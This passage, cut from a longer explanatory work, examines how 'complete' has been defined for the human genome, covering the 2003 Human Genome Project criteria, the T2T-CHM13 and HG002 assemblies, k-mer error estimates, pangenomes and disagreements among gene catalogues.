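The wording of the rule on gaps changed several times. At Bermuda in 1997, the long-term goal was no gaps. The 1998 plan allowed irreducible gaps. In June 2000, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) told journalists that the ultimate goal was a sequence with no gaps and 99.99 percent accuracy, and mentioned no exception. Its 2001 finishing rules repeated "no gaps" as the standard but also included provisions for unresolved repeats. By April 2003, the definition included the exception for irreducible gaps.

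If a project counts as complete once it has done everything current methods allow, one with poor methods could finish early with much still missing. This rule worked for the genome because the consortium also required a minimum share of the sequence, and because the remaining gaps were few and had known positions.

The gaps were also of a recognisable kind. In 2004 the consortium counted 308 in the euchromatin, with about 28 million letters missing. Of the 273 in the interior, 215 had no clone and 58 had a clone that nobody could sequence reliably. About half of the gaps without a clone lay next to segmental duplications, long stretches that occur in two or more nearly identical copies and make up only about 5 percent of the euchromatin. These duplications are hard to map because two slightly different clones may come from two places in the genome, or from the same place on the two chromosomes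 a person inherits from their parents. The worst case was the area around the centromere of chromosome 9, which has 0.3 percent of the genome but had about 12 percent of the interior and boundary gaps of this type.

More sequencing of the same sort would not have resolved such cases. Collins described the declaration to Genome Biology as "the end of the high-throughput phase", and NHGRI said that industrial-scale sequencing had reached its "natural conclusion". The remaining work needed individual research projects and new technology. When Cole and colleagues later closed gaps on chromosome 22, one of their methods was to design primers inside the gaps using the corresponding DNA from the chimpanzee genome, which had not been sequenced in 1999.

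### The euchromatin boundary

The 99 percent depends on what the consortium left out of the total. In June 2000 NHGRI stated that the project aimed to sequence the euchromatin, and gave two reasons for excluding the heterochromatin. Its long repeats encode little genetic information, and the bacterial cloning systems do not recover them. The second reason is the stronger, since nobody could be sure what was in DNA that nobody had read. (The 2022 assembly has since filled in these regions.)

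The 2004 figures show how much the boundary matters. The consortium put the missing heterochromatin at about 198 million letters in 33 regions, which include all 24 types of centromere and the short arms of five chromosomes. It put the euchromatin at 2.88 billion letters and the whole genome at 3.08 billion. The same sequence therefore gives two percentages:

- 2.85 / 2.88 = 99 percent of the euchromatin
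- 2.85 / 3.08 = 92.5 percent of the genome

Later popular accounts often use the lower figure. For example, yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?* gives more than 92 percent, which it describes as the most that was technologically possible at the time.

The boundary of heterochromatin was also less sharp than these sums make it appear. Microscopists define heterochromatin by how parts of a chromosome take up stain. Sequencing centres needed a definition based on DNA sequence, and in practice they used the word for large regions made up almost entirely of tandem repeats. Near the centromeres, however, genes, duplicated stretches and islands of repeats can be mixed together, with no exact position where one kind of DNA ends and the other begins.

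The consortium could at least check whether its sequence reached both ends of the 43 chromosome arms it had targeted. At the inner end, the sequence on 30 arms ran into the kinds of repeats expected near a centromere. On the other 13 it stopped without reaching such repeats, so there may have been ordinary sequence beyond. At the outer end, 21 arms had continuous sequence up to the telomere. The denominator of 2.88 billion bases was therefore an estimate, though a fairly tight one.

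The consortium checked completeness in two ways that did not depend on adding up estimated gaps. It took 5,000 small pieces of human DNA, which another project had picked at random, read both ends of each, and looked for those ends in the finished sequence. After setting aside heterochromatic repeats and other artefacts, it could place 99.3 percent of the reads. For another 0.6 percent, neither end of the piece matched anything, and these probably came from known gaps. The consortium also searched for 17,458 known genes, using copies of the messenger RNA that cells make from them, and found 99.74 percent over virtually their whole length. It acknowledged that the gene test somewhat overstates completeness, because the centres had made a special effort to capture missing genes. The test with random pieces has no such bias, and it supports the claim that less than 1 percent of the euchromatin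 was absent. It does not measure how much heterochromatin was missing, since the consortium removed those reads before counting.

### The price of a letter

In 1998 the large centres paid about 50 cents for each finished letter, and about 2.8 billion letters remained. Finishing them would have cost $1.4 billion at that price, $700 million at the target of 25 cents, and about $250 million at the 9 cents the centres reached in November 2002.

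The end date followed from a similar division, and outsiders could check it. The 1998 plan called for a capacity of at least 500 million finished letters a year by the end of 2003, which was too low by the plan's own figures. If the centres had finished a third of the genome by the end of 2001, they would have had to finish about a billion letters in each of the next two years. The 500 million may have referred only to the American centres, which expected to contribute 60 to 70 percent of the sequence, but even they would have needed 600 to 700 million. The forecast held because the centres far exceeded the minimum, reaching more than 1,400 million letters a year. If they had fallen behind, a funder could have calculated how much extra capacity to buy.

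The project's reported cost is a poor guide to the cost of sequencing because it also covers mapping, the genomes of other organisms, new technology and research on ethics. NHGRI put that total at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against the $3 billion that Congress had been expecting. It put the cost of the draft at about $300 million worldwide, and in 2004 the consortium estimated that the finishing phase had taken about as much time and money again. That suggests the sequence cost roughly $600 million in total, or 21 cents a letter, so 9 cents was the price at the end of the project, not the average. It also suggests that about half the sequencing money went on turning a draft with around 90 percent of the information into a finished sequence with around 99 percent.

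The cost of sequencing the remaining 1 percent could not be forecast in this way. Cole and colleagues needed 51 separate clones and PCR products to close or narrow the seven gaps near the end of chromosome 22, and they had to work out a different approach for each gap. This gave the consortium a practical reason to stop where it did, because neither the method nor the forecast worked beyond that point.

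Meanwhile the price of ordinary sequencing kept falling. In April 2003 NHGRI called for technology that could sequence anyone's whole genome for less than $1,000. By the time of the 2022 assembly, sequencing a human genome cost a few hundred dollars on machines that read several hundred letters at a time, according to Simply Forensic's *The first complete, gapless sequence of a human genome*. At 9 cents a letter, 2.85 billion letters come to $257 million, so the price had fallen by a factor of between half a million and a million.

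The cost of the Human Genome Project and the price of sequencing a person's genome today are for different products. A laboratory today can compare its reads with an existing reference and does not have to build a finished sequence. Short reads alone still leave gaps in an assembly, because a million-fold drop in the cost of reading a letter of DNA does little to resolve repeats longer than the reads.

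### Was it finished?

Some people thought at the time that "completed" was too strong a word. Genome Biology opened its report by saying that the sequence was "not completely complete, and perhaps never will be". The cancer geneticist Bert Vogelstein joked to the journal that the sequence was "certainly more finished than it was when it was first finished". He said that completing the project would require attention to all the variation between people, because every person has a different genome.

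His serious point is about the choice of target. The consortium had promised one reference sequence and had a separate goal for genetic variation, which it exceeded by a factor of 37. This will not satisfy someone who thinks "the human genome" should mean the DNA of the whole species, but no finite sequencing project could have met that standard in 2003.

The criticism about publicity is harder to dismiss. According to USINFO (2003), an American government information service, the heads of government of the six participating countries announced that the consortium had decoded "all the chapters" of the instruction book of human life. A reader would not have guessed from this that about 7 percent of the letters were missing. The dates were also chosen partly for ceremony. Collins and Celera's president, Craig Venter, had agreed on a joint announcement for June 2000 after private meetings at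 the home of a Department of Energy official. The 2003 declaration fell in the anniversary month of the double helix paper. The criterion did not require the declaration to be made on 14 April, and the centres kept improving the sequence afterwards.

The consortium's defenders can fairly say that it stated its exclusions openly in 2000 and 2004. In 2000, NHGRI named the heterochromatin, explained why the project would not sequence it, and estimated that it made up about 10 percent of the genome. The 2004 paper lists the excluded regions with their sizes. The press release of April 2003 was less forthcoming. It explained that the remaining gaps were regions that current technology could not resolve, and it gave its 99 percent as a share of the "gene-containing regions", which implied that other regions were excluded. But it never mentioned heterochromatin or said how much of the genome had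 been excluded.

The denominator and the announcement date were therefore matters of convention, but the numbers of gaps and errors were not. Other scientists could check whether the sequence had 400 gaps or 150,000, and whether it had one error in 100,000 letters or one in 1,000. Anyone who disagreed with the consortium's denominator could substitute their own and calculate that the sequence was 92.5 percent complete.

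### Six grades in place of two

"Finished" had a clear meaning for the human genome because one consortium had defined it for one target. The term worked much less well for the many cheap genomes that followed. In 2009 Patrick Chain, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and colleagues from several sequencing centres proposed six categories to replace "draft" and "finished". Chain told the DOE Joint Genome Institute that having only two options had forced the centres to create internal definitions. His senior co-author, Chris Detter, described a "developing confusion" over which data were of high quality in the Sanger Institute's announcement.

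The lowest grade is the "standard draft", the minimum for submission to the public databases. Scientific American's *Geneticists call for better draft sequences* describes it as an inexpensive and incomplete first pass. Four new grades lie between this and "finished", based partly on how much work a laboratory has put into repairing the assembly. One of these, "noncontiguous finished", is for sequence in which the laboratory has tried to close every gap and only the hardest ones remain. The human sequence of 2003 would have fitted that description well.

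## The telomere-to-telomere genome of 2022

Geneticists went on repairing the reference sequence after 2004, but the version they released in 2013, called GRCh38, still had 151 million unknown letters, and they made little progress on them for several years. The Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) Consortium, which Adam Phillippy and Karen Miga founded in 2019 according to the review *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, finally read almost all of them. The consortium's name is also a completion criterion: each chromosome should be one unbroken sequence from the telomere at one end to the telomere at the other. An outsider can check this chromosome by chromosome. Unlike the 2003 definition, it makes no exception for regions that the technology of the time could not resolve.

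### Why the last 8 percent was hard

Most of the missing sequence lay in the centromeres, in segmental duplications and on the short arms of five chromosomes. In a centromere, neighbouring repeat units differ noticeably from one another, but they form larger blocks that repeat many times with very few changes. The five short arms also closely resemble each other. When Nurk and colleagues compared them in windows of 5,000 letters, the median identity between arms was 98.7 percent, and every window had at least one match of 80 percent or more. A short read from one of these arms could therefore have come from any of the five.

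GRCh38 also had gaps that more sequencing of the old kind could not have closed. The centres had built it from clones of several people's DNA, and people differ in the arrangement of some regions. If the sequences on either side of a gap came from people with different arrangements, no real DNA would fit between them. Nurk and colleagues call several of the gaps unsolvable for this reason. For the centromeres, GRCh38 had no true sequence, only computer-generated models meant to attract reads that would otherwise align to the wrong places.

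### One accurate read and one long read

Two sequencing technologies made the missing regions readable. PacBio's HiFi method sequences the same circular molecule many times and combines the results into one read of about 20,000 letters, with an error rate of about 0.1 percent. Oxford Nanopore's machines pull a single strand of DNA through a tiny pore and infer the letters from changes in an electric current. Their "ultra-long" reads exceed 100,000 letters and sometimes a million, but had error rates of several percent at the time.

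If two copies of a repeat are 99.9 percent identical, a read of 20,000 letters from one contains about 20 letters that distinguish it from the other. At an error rate of 5 percent, the read also contains about 1,000 mistakes, which obscure the real differences. At 0.1 percent, it contains about 20 mistakes. These mostly fall in different places in different reads, whereas the real differences recur, so a program can separate the two. Where two copies are identical for longer than a HiFi read, the program needs an ultra-long read to span the identical stretch.

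Researchers used nanopore reads first, assembling the centromere of a Y chromosome with them in 2018. In 2020, *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* reported the first gapless assembly of a human chromosome. The assembly closed the 29 gaps left in the X chromosome and reconstructed a centromere array of about 3.1 million letters.

### Why the consortium chose CHM13

An ordinary human cell has a set of chromosomes from each parent, so in the most repetitive regions it is hard to tell the two parents' versions of one location from two copies of a repeat. The same problem had held up the mapping of segmental duplications.

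The consortium avoided this problem by sequencing CHM13, a cell line from a complete hydatidiform mole. This is an abnormal pregnancy in which the fertilised egg loses the mother's chromosomes and duplicates the father's. CHM13 therefore has two nearly identical copies of every chromosome. Nurk and colleagues found only a few thousand small differences between the copies, and one deletion of roughly a million letters on chromosome 15. So when a difference recurs across reads, those reads almost always come from different places in the genome.

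Choosing CHM13 also simplified the target. The consortium had to read 23 strings instead of 46, and each corresponded to a real chromosome, unlike the patchwork strings of GRCh38. But the genome doesn't belong to anyone who was ever born. Nurk and colleagues compared it with diverse samples from living people and found no apparent excess of rare variants or gene-disabling variants. Most of the genome's ancestry is European.

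### From reads to chromosomes

The consortium sequenced CHM13 to 30× coverage with HiFi reads and 120× coverage with ultra-long nanopore reads. It also collected short reads and several kinds of data on the large-scale arrangement of the chromosomes.

Most HiFi errors are miscounts in runs of a single letter or in simple repeats. The assembly program therefore began by shortening every run to one letter, so that GATTTACCA became GATACA. It then aligned the shortened reads to one another, corrected small errors, and ignored differences within simple repeats such as CACACA. This made the reads accurate enough for the program to accept an overlap between two reads only if it matched exactly, so a single real difference between two copies of a repeat was enough to keep their reads apart.

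The program used these overlaps to build a graph. Each node was a stretch of sequence without ambiguity, and each link joined two stretches that overlapped. The nodes formed a line where a chromosome had no long exact repeats. When the reads could not distinguish the copies of a repeat, the program merged them into one node with several links in and out. Most chromosomes formed nearly straight lines, which suggests that the genome has few perfect repeats longer than about 10,000 letters that lie far apart. The five chromosomes with repetitive short arms formed a single connected tangle.

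A chromosome's sequence is a route through this graph that passes through repeated nodes more than once. To find the route, the team first estimated from coverage how often each node should occur. Suppose nodes that occur once have a coverage of 35, a node R between A and B has 105, and a node L, which forms a loop with R, has 70. Then R must occur three times and L twice, and the only possible route is A R L R L R B. The team resolved most of the tangles by hand this way.

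Where the counts allowed more than one route, the team aligned ultra-long reads to the possible routes to choose the right one. HiFi reads were scarce in stretches made up mostly of G and A, and the team filled the resulting breaks with sequence from an earlier assembly that relied on nanopore reads. Once the routes were settled, the program used the original reads to restore the runs to their proper lengths. Finally, the team compared the draft with all the data it had collected and corrected 4 large errors and 993 small ones.

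This method needed a good deal of expert judgement. Antipov, Rautiainen and colleagues (2025) call it "semimanual" in *Verkko2 integrates proximity-ligation data with long-read De Bruijn graphs*. They report that the first version of their program, Verkko, later automated the process but could complete only about half the chromosomes of an ordinary two-copy genome.

### What the new sequence contained

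Nurk and colleagues compared the assembly, called T2T-CHM13, with GRCh38 as follows, leaving out GRCh38's Y chromosome:

| | GRCh38 | T2T-CHM13 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled letters | 2.92 billion | 3.05 billion |
| Letters missing in gaps | 120 million | 0 |
| Contigs | 949 | 24 |
| Letters in regions with known or suspected problems | 230 million | 8 million |
| Annotated genes | 60,090 | 63,494 |
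| Protein-coding genes | 19,890 | 19,969 |

The 24 contigs are the 22 numbered chromosomes, the X, and the small, separate mitochondrial genome. The assembly added or corrected 238 million letters, about three quarters of them in centromeric repeats. Of the 238 million, 182 million had no counterpart in GRCh38. These new regions contain 1,956 predicted genes, 99 of which probably code for proteins, though the number of human genes is unsettled.

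The excluded part of the genome held few protein-coding genes, as the planners of the Human Genome Project had expected. But leaving it out caused errors elsewhere. CHM13 has 23 related copies of a gene called FRG1, which lies in a region associated with a form of muscular dystrophy, and GRCh38 has only 9. When a laboratory aligns someone's reads to GRCh38, reads from the missing copies align to one of the copies it does have and look like mutations there. Reanalyzing 3,202 people's genomes with CHM13 removed tens of thousands of spurious variants per person. The gaps left in 2003 therefore made the finished part less reliable to use, even where its sequence was correct.

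### Estimating errors without a correct copy

Nurk and colleagues estimated the error rate of T2T-CHM13 at about one in 10 million letters, a thousandth of the Bermuda limit. That would be about 300 wrong letters in the whole genome.

Nobody had a correct copy of CHM13 to compare the assembly with, so the estimate rests on the test that Li and Durbin describe, which looks for k-mers (short strings of k consecutive letters) that occur in the assembly but never in the reads. Rhie, Walenz and colleagues (2020) show in *Merqury* how to turn the result into an error rate.

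A wrong letter affects every k-mer that contains it. Suppose the true sequence is GATTACA and the assembly has GATCACA. With k set to 3, the assembly's k-mers are GAT, ATC, TCA, CAC and ACA, and the middle three are wrong. In practice k is usually about 21. There are more than four trillion possible strings of that length, so a wrong one rarely matches another part of the genome by chance.

Let n be the number of k-mers in the assembly and m the number that never occur in the reads. If each letter is correct with probability P, independently of the others, a k-mer is correct with probability P^k. The observed share of correct k-mers is 1 − m/n, so P = (1 − m/n)^(1/k), and the error rate per letter is

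E = 1 − (1 − m/n)^(1/k)

Rhie and colleagues then convert E to a standard quality score. Suppose an assembled stretch has 3 million k-mers of 21 letters, and 630 of them are missing from the reads. Then m/n is 0.00021 and E is about 0.00001, which is one error in 100,000 letters, or Q50. A direct count gives the same rate, since 630 missing k-mers at 21 per error make 30 errors in 3 million letters.

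To estimate completeness, the program also takes the k-mers that occur often enough in the reads to be real and calculates what share of them appear in the assembly.

These estimates have known weaknesses, most of which Rhie and colleagues point out. Errors tend to cluster, and two wrong letters side by side spoil only 22 k-mers, so the formula counts them as about one error. If the reads miss part of the genome, correct letters there look like errors. If the reads contain many errors, some mistakes in the assembly will match errors in the reads. The method also barely detects large structural errors. If an assembly has a long stretch the wrong way round, almost every k-mer in it still counts as correct, because the program treats a k-mer and its counterpart on the opposite strand as the same.

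The T2T team needed other evidence for the large-scale structure. Coverage was nearly even along the chromosomes, which suggests that the assembly had not collapsed or duplicated repeats. The team also found no large errors when it checked the assembly against data on which parts of the DNA lie close together in the cell and on the direction in which each stretch runs. The assembly agreed with 644 of 647 cloned pieces of CHM13 that laboratories had sequenced earlier, and the team traced the three disagreements to mistakes in the clones. These checks are much better evidence on large errors than the 13 cases behind the 2004 audit. They are weakest in the newly assembled regions, because the older technologies that would serve as an independent check often cannot read those regions.

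### The arrays that stayed a model

The hardest part of the genome was the ribosomal DNA, or rDNA, arrays of near-identical 45,000-letter units on the short arms of five chromosomes. In CHM13 these arrays total about 10 million letters. The team could not find a route through them in the main graph, so it built a separate graph for each array, sorted the units into types and estimated the number of each type from how many nanopore reads supported it.

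On chromosomes 14 and 22, nearly all the units are of one type, and the team could line them up. On chromosomes 13, 15 and 21, several types are mixed together, and even the ultra-long reads were too short to show their order. So the team grouped the units of each type into a block, using the estimated number of each, and told users to treat these three arrays as model sequences. The 2001 finishing rules had allowed something similar for unresolved tandem repeats.

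T2T-CHM13 has no gaps partly because the units in its ribosomal DNA (rDNA) arrays were put in an invented order where the true order is unknown. Nurk and colleagues disclosed this, and rDNA makes up only 0.3 percent of the assembly, but it is an exception to their description of the genome as "truly complete". In May 2026, *A complete human pancreatic cancer genome* noted that still nobody had fully assembled these arrays.

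At least the number of units is roughly right. The assembly has 219, so two identical sets would have 438. A laboratory count of the units in the cells gave 409, plus or minus 9. Most of the difference is because one copy of chromosome 15 lacks about a million letters of its array, or roughly 22 units.

The arrays also raise a question about what the target is, because their length varies between people and even within one body. Nurk and colleagues cite an average of 315 units per person, with a standard deviation of 104, and link the changes within a body especially to ageing and some cancers. *Complete genomes of a multi-generational pedigree* reports totals between 554 and 625 units within one family. Even if a laboratory read every unit in one DNA sample in the right order, another sample from the same person might not match it exactly.

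### The Y chromosome and a complete pair of genomes

T2T-CHM13 has no Y chromosome because a mole whose sex chromosomes are both Ys does not survive. The consortium added a Y from HG002, a widely studied cell line from a man whose parents have also had their DNA sequenced. The reference therefore came from more than one person again, although each chromosome came from only one. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* reports that the complete Y of 2023 added more than 30 million letters and 41 genes to the previous version, and that researchers also assembled 43 other Y chromosomes.

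That "complete" Y later proved to have a structural error, a stretch that ran the wrong way round. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) mention this known inversion in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*. They used a corrected version in the next project, sequencing both of HG002's chromosome sets in full. Phillippy, also a senior author of this work, compared the task to tipping two similar jigsaw puzzles into one box and then assembling both.

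Hansen and colleagues called their effort the Q100 Project. Q100 would mean fewer than one error in 10 billion letters, in a genome of 6 billion, and they acknowledge that nobody could achieve or even verify this with present technology. The team used Verkko to combine HiFi and nanopore reads, and used short reads from HG002's parents to tell which parent each sequence came from. An initial assembly had 25 of the 46 chromosomes without a gap, and they resolved most of the others by hand. Three rounds of polishing then made 38,037 small corrections and 210 larger patches.

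To decide which corrections to make, the team grouped the proposed changes by type, had volunteers examine a random sample from each group, and applied the whole group if the volunteers judged more than half of the sample correct. This rule could let through a group in which nearly half the changes were wrong, but the estimated error rate still fell from about one in 2 million letters to one in 8 million.

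Here is how the three main results compare on the consortium's own terms:

| | 2004 sequence | T2T-CHM13, 2022 | T2T-HG002, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Euchromatin of a composite reference | One chromosome set, without a Y | Both chromosome sets of one man |
| Letters | 2.85 billion | 3.05 billion | 6.0 billion |
| Gaps | 341 | None, but three arrays are models | 9, all in the rDNA |
| Estimated error rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 8 million |

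The HG002 assembly has nine gaps and CHM13 has none, but HG002 is more accurate in this respect because Hansen and colleagues left the unknown arrays blank, at their estimated lengths, instead of guessing the order of the repeats. They also list 3,172 regions, making up 0.65 percent of the genome, in which they have less confidence. These include all the rDNA. HG002 may not have been the first complete two-copy genome. *A Telomere-to-telomere Diploid Reference Genome and Centromere Structure of the Chinese Quartet* describes two earlier genomes of Han Chinese people, T2T-CN1 and T2T-YAO, as complete in the same sense.

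The HG002 genome serves mainly as a benchmark. Laboratories had long tested their methods against a list of HG002's known differences from GRCh38. The best programs scored close to 0.999 out of 1, which suggested there was little left to improve. But the test excluded both sex chromosomes and 12 percent of the remaining chromosomes, including many of the hardest regions. With the complete genome, a laboratory can compare any read or assembly from HG002 with the correct sequence. By this measure, the best method that aligns reads to a reference recovered 93 to 98 percent of the genome, at a quality of Q35 to Q40. An assembly from 2024 recovered 99.94 percent at Q51.

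The benchmark also allowed a test of k-mer estimates against something close to the truth. For three older assemblies based on PacBio reads, Merqury's scores were too high by 7.9, 7.9 and 11.7 points, which means the assemblies had between 6 and 15 times as many errors as it predicted. Hansen and colleagues say this happened because some of the k-mers also came from PacBio reads, and so shared the assemblies' biases, and because the method does not penalise missing or collapsed sequence. The estimates also depend on k. For the finished HG002 genome, 31-letter strings gave Q68.9 and 21-letter strings gave Q76.2, a fivefold difference in the error rate. The estimates for CHM13 and HG002 are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, though a correction of this size would still leave both far inside the Bermuda limit.

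Anyone producing a perfect sequence of HG002 would still have to choose which version of the genome to describe. Earlier work had found 85 positions where between 5 and 30 percent of the reference DNA has a different letter, because the cells had mutated as they multiplied. That is about one position in 70 million, so the DNA is less uniform than Q100 would require. The cells were also descended from immune cells that had already rearranged their antibody genes, so in those genes the sequence differs from the one the man inherited. Hansen and colleagues define the target as the most common letter at each position in one batch of DNA. They say the benchmark should change if anyone has to make a new batch.

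### One genome or a population

By 2026, laboratories were producing many near-complete genomes. Phillippy estimates that each costs about $5,000, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. *Complex genetic variation in nearly complete human genomes* (2025) covers 65 people. The researchers assembled each person's two sets of chromosomes separately, closed 92 percent of the gaps left in earlier assemblies, and completed 39 percent of the chromosomes from end to end. Full completion is still not routine. According to *Human acrocentric chromosome short arm de novo mutation and recombination*, a typical two-copy assembly has 50 to 100 gaps, many of them on the short arms of the five acrocentric chromosomes.

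With many genomes available, geneticists began to build pangenomes. A pangenome is a collection of genomes from different people, aligned to show where they agree and differ. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium's *Release Timeline* lists a first release of 47 genomes in 2023, a second of more than 200 in 2025, and a third, planned for summer 2026, of more than 350 "essentially complete" genomes. According to ASHG (2026), a session at the American Society of Human Genetics on 24 October 2026 covered the third release.

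Sequencing a population can have a completion criterion, even though every child is born with some new mutations. Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) show this in *HPRC2*, the paper on the second release, by fixing a frequency threshold and a population to measure against. They used the 7,274,300 small variants found on at least 1 percent of chromosomes in All of Us, an American health study with about 440,000 sequenced participants. The first release, with 88 chromosome sets by their count, contained 91.9 percent of these variants, and the second, with 460 sets, contained 99.4 percent. They project that 932 sets, from 466 people, would contain 99.9 percent.

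That calculation resembles the ones the sequencing centres made in the 1990s, with a denominator, a count and a forecast that someone could use to decide when to stop. But it depends heavily on the 1 percent threshold. The second release contained only 83 percent of variants with a frequency of at least 0.1 percent, and Lucas and colleagues expect that capturing more than 99 percent of them would take well over a thousand sets.

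The choice of variants matters as much as the threshold. The list came from short reads, which are poor at detecting variants in duplicated and repetitive sequence, so it leaves out much of the hardest material, as the euchromatin boundary did in 2003. Other measures have not levelled off. The number of different versions of tandem repeats that Lucas and colleagues found rose by 60 percent between the two releases, and the share of the sequence that all the genomes have in common, in the same order, fell from about 85 percent to just over 70 percent. Large sections of the pangenome are also still unreliable. Only 35 percent of its chromosomes run from end to end without a gap, and the short arms of the five repetitive chromosomes are usually wrong or incomplete.

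Other national projects have also found a great deal of new sequence. AZoLifeSciences' *1,116 Genomes Mapped to Reveal Hidden Human DNA Variation* (2026) describes a Chinese pangenome with about 405 million letters that are in neither CHM13 nor GRCh38, although its researchers assembled only 55 of the 1,116 genomes from scratch. *An Icelandic pangenome reference* adds 361 Icelanders to the 47 people in the first release, which roughly doubles the number of small variants. This is consistent with the 99 percent figure because most variants in a population are rare and fall below the 1 percent threshold.

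Vogelstein's objection in 2003, that every person has a different genome, was therefore right about the population but less applicable to a single genome. One person's DNA sequence is a definite target, apart from the rDNA and the mutations that build up among cells, and laboratories have read all but a fraction of a percent of it. To define completeness for the whole population, geneticists have to decide which differences are common enough to count. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium uses a working threshold of 1 percent, but a medical geneticist looking for the cause of a rare disease would have good reason to reject it.

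## The human gene catalogue, which has no agreed end

The Human Genome Project set out to determine the sequence and to find "the location of the estimated 100,000 human genes" (Salzberg, 2018, *Open questions*). Geneticists have nearly finished the sequence but are still revising the list of genes. *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala et al., 2024) describes one of the main catalogues as a mature project that will remain "a work in progress for years to come".

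A protein-coding gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, which it then uses as instructions for building a protein. Other genes produce RNA that has a function of its own. The longer RNAs of this kind are called long non-coding RNAs, or lncRNAs.

### Counting the genes

Estimates of the number of human genes are much older than the genome sequence. *Alternative Transcripts Diversify Genome Function* traces them back to 1948, when James Spuhler scaled up from the fruit fly to estimate 42,000. In 1964 a geneticist named Vogel assumed that all human DNA codes for proteins and that a typical gene is as long as the one for haemoglobin. That gave 6.7 million genes, a figure he found "disturbingly high". Assuming a longer typical gene, based on insect chromosomes, lowered the estimate to 67,000.

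The figure of 100,000 came partly from a similar division, of the genome's 3 billion letters by 30,000 letters per gene. *The Gene Guessing Game* pointed out in 2000 that genes covered only 32.4 percent of the two chromosomes sequenced by then. With that correction and an average gene length of 28,000 letters, the estimate falls to about 35,000. In the same year, according to *Pseudogene-derived lncRNAs*, another group used short sequences of RNA copies to estimate 120,000 genes.

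The sequence lowered the count quickly. Salzberg gives 31,000 and 26,588 protein-coding genes for the two genome papers of 2001, and an estimate of 24,000 for the consortium's 2004 paper. Later counts come from GENCODE, a European-led catalogue that began as part of ENCODE, a project to map the working elements of the genome. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, gave the count from an early release. Salzberg, Mudge and colleagues and the statistics that GENCODE publishes supply the others:

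| Year | GENCODE release | Protein-coding genes | lncRNA genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7 | 20,687 | 9,640 |
| 2018 | 28 | 19,901 | 15,779 |
| 2022 | 41 | 19,370 | 19,095 |
| 2024 | 47 | 19,433 | 35,934 |
| 2026 | 50 | 19,442 | 35,885 |

Release 50, which GENCODE (2026) dates to June, has only 72 more protein-coding genes than the 2022 release but nearly twice as many lncRNA genes. Annotators also make many revisions that don't show in the steady coding total. Mudge and colleagues report that in about two years annotators changed close to a quarter of the human and mouse genes and pseudogenes (disabled copies of genes) in some way.

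### Why the catalogues disagree

Three groups of curators maintain the main lists of protein-coding genes: GENCODE, the American RefSeq, and UniProtKB, which starts from proteins. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) merged the three lists in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues* and found 21,871 genes. All three groups accepted 19,268 of them and disagreed about the other 2,603, or 12 percent.

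Much of this disagreement concerns what to call a gene. In 669 of the disputed cases, the cell sometimes keeps copying past the end of one gene into its neighbour, and a catalogue has listed the combined "readthrough" product as a separate gene. Another 429 are fragments that immune cells join to make antibodies and similar receptors. GENCODE's latest release has 19,442 protein-coding genes without the readthrough genes and 20,107 with them. Whether to count them changes the total far more than four years of new evidence did.

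Without these two classes, only 112 GENCODE genes are missing from at least one of the other two lists. The curators have been working together to reconcile their lists, so this agreement is weaker evidence of a nearly finished catalogue than it would be if they had worked independently, like two laboratories sequencing the same clone. Maquedano and colleagues think that as many as 3,000 genes may be wrongly classified as coding, including some that all three groups accept. One is HIGD2B, a copy of an older gene. Its instructions for making a protein are intact and the testis makes RNA from it, but nobody has found the protein, even in the many experiments on testis tissue. In most related monkeys, mutations have disabled the gene.

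A statistical test supports their suspicion about the disputed genes. Some single-letter changes in a coding gene alter the protein, and others, called silent changes, do not. Natural selection tends to remove harmful protein changes before they become common, so in a real coding gene the ratio of altering to silent changes should be lower among common variants than among rare ones. Maquedano and colleagues found that the ratio fell from 1.96 among rare variants to 0.9 among common ones for genes with detected protein fragments, but only from 2.31 to 2.24 for the 681 RefSeq genes that at least one other group rejected. Selection therefore seems not to act on the proteins most of these genes would encode. The test works on groups of genes, so it cannot show which of the 681 are exceptions.

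Annotators also have to decide how much evidence to require. Mudge and colleagues say they decide on the balance of probability. They reclassified the muscle gene MYH16 from pseudogene to coding gene after finding that cells make a shortened protein from it, though nobody knows what the protein does. They kept URAD on the coding list even though there is no evidence of its protein and humans lack the chemical pathway it once served. Its coding sequence is intact, cells make RNA from it, and the annotators saw no way to prove that it has no function.

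The threshold matters even more for short sequences. Ribo-seq, which sequences the pieces of RNA that a cell is translating into protein at a given moment, finds thousands of translated stretches that no catalogue lists as coding genes. In 2022 a consortium listed 7,264 of them, including only those that were longer than 16 three-letter units and began with the usual start signal. Chothani, Ruiz-Orera and colleagues (2026), in *An expanded reference catalog of translated open reading frames for biomedical research*, dropped both restrictions, added more data and listed 28,359. For 10,127 of these, the evidence of translation is as good as for accepted coding genes. If translation were enough to make a gene, the list of coding genes would grow by half. GENCODE requires more than translation, and it added only ten new coding genes while compiling the 2022 list.

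The last source of disagreement is sampling. Cells in different tissues use different genes, so a laboratory that has sequenced RNA from liver and blood will miss a gene that only the retina uses. *The Gene Guessing Game* noted that the early experiments never established how many kinds of cell would have to be surveyed. Salzberg expects that a thorough survey may take many more years.

More sampling also brings in more doubtful entries. *CHESS*, a catalogue built from 9,795 RNA sequencing experiments, has 323,258 distinct RNA transcripts, against 157,766 in RefSeq, and its compilers concluded that much of what cells transcribe is noise. In 2018, the four catalogues that Salzberg compared listed between 14,720 and 18,484 lncRNA genes. GENCODE's count rose suddenly after 2022, mainly because of one project that used long reads to search more than 300,000 regions for RNA. Nobody knows the total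 number of lncRNA genes, so finding more doesn't show how many remain, whereas a sequencing centre in 1999 could subtract the DNA it had sequenced from 3 billion bases.

### ENCODE's 80 percent

ENCODE aimed to map all the functional elements in the genome, which required a definition of "functional". The consortium chose an operational definition, under which a segment was functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein or an RNA, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as protein binding.

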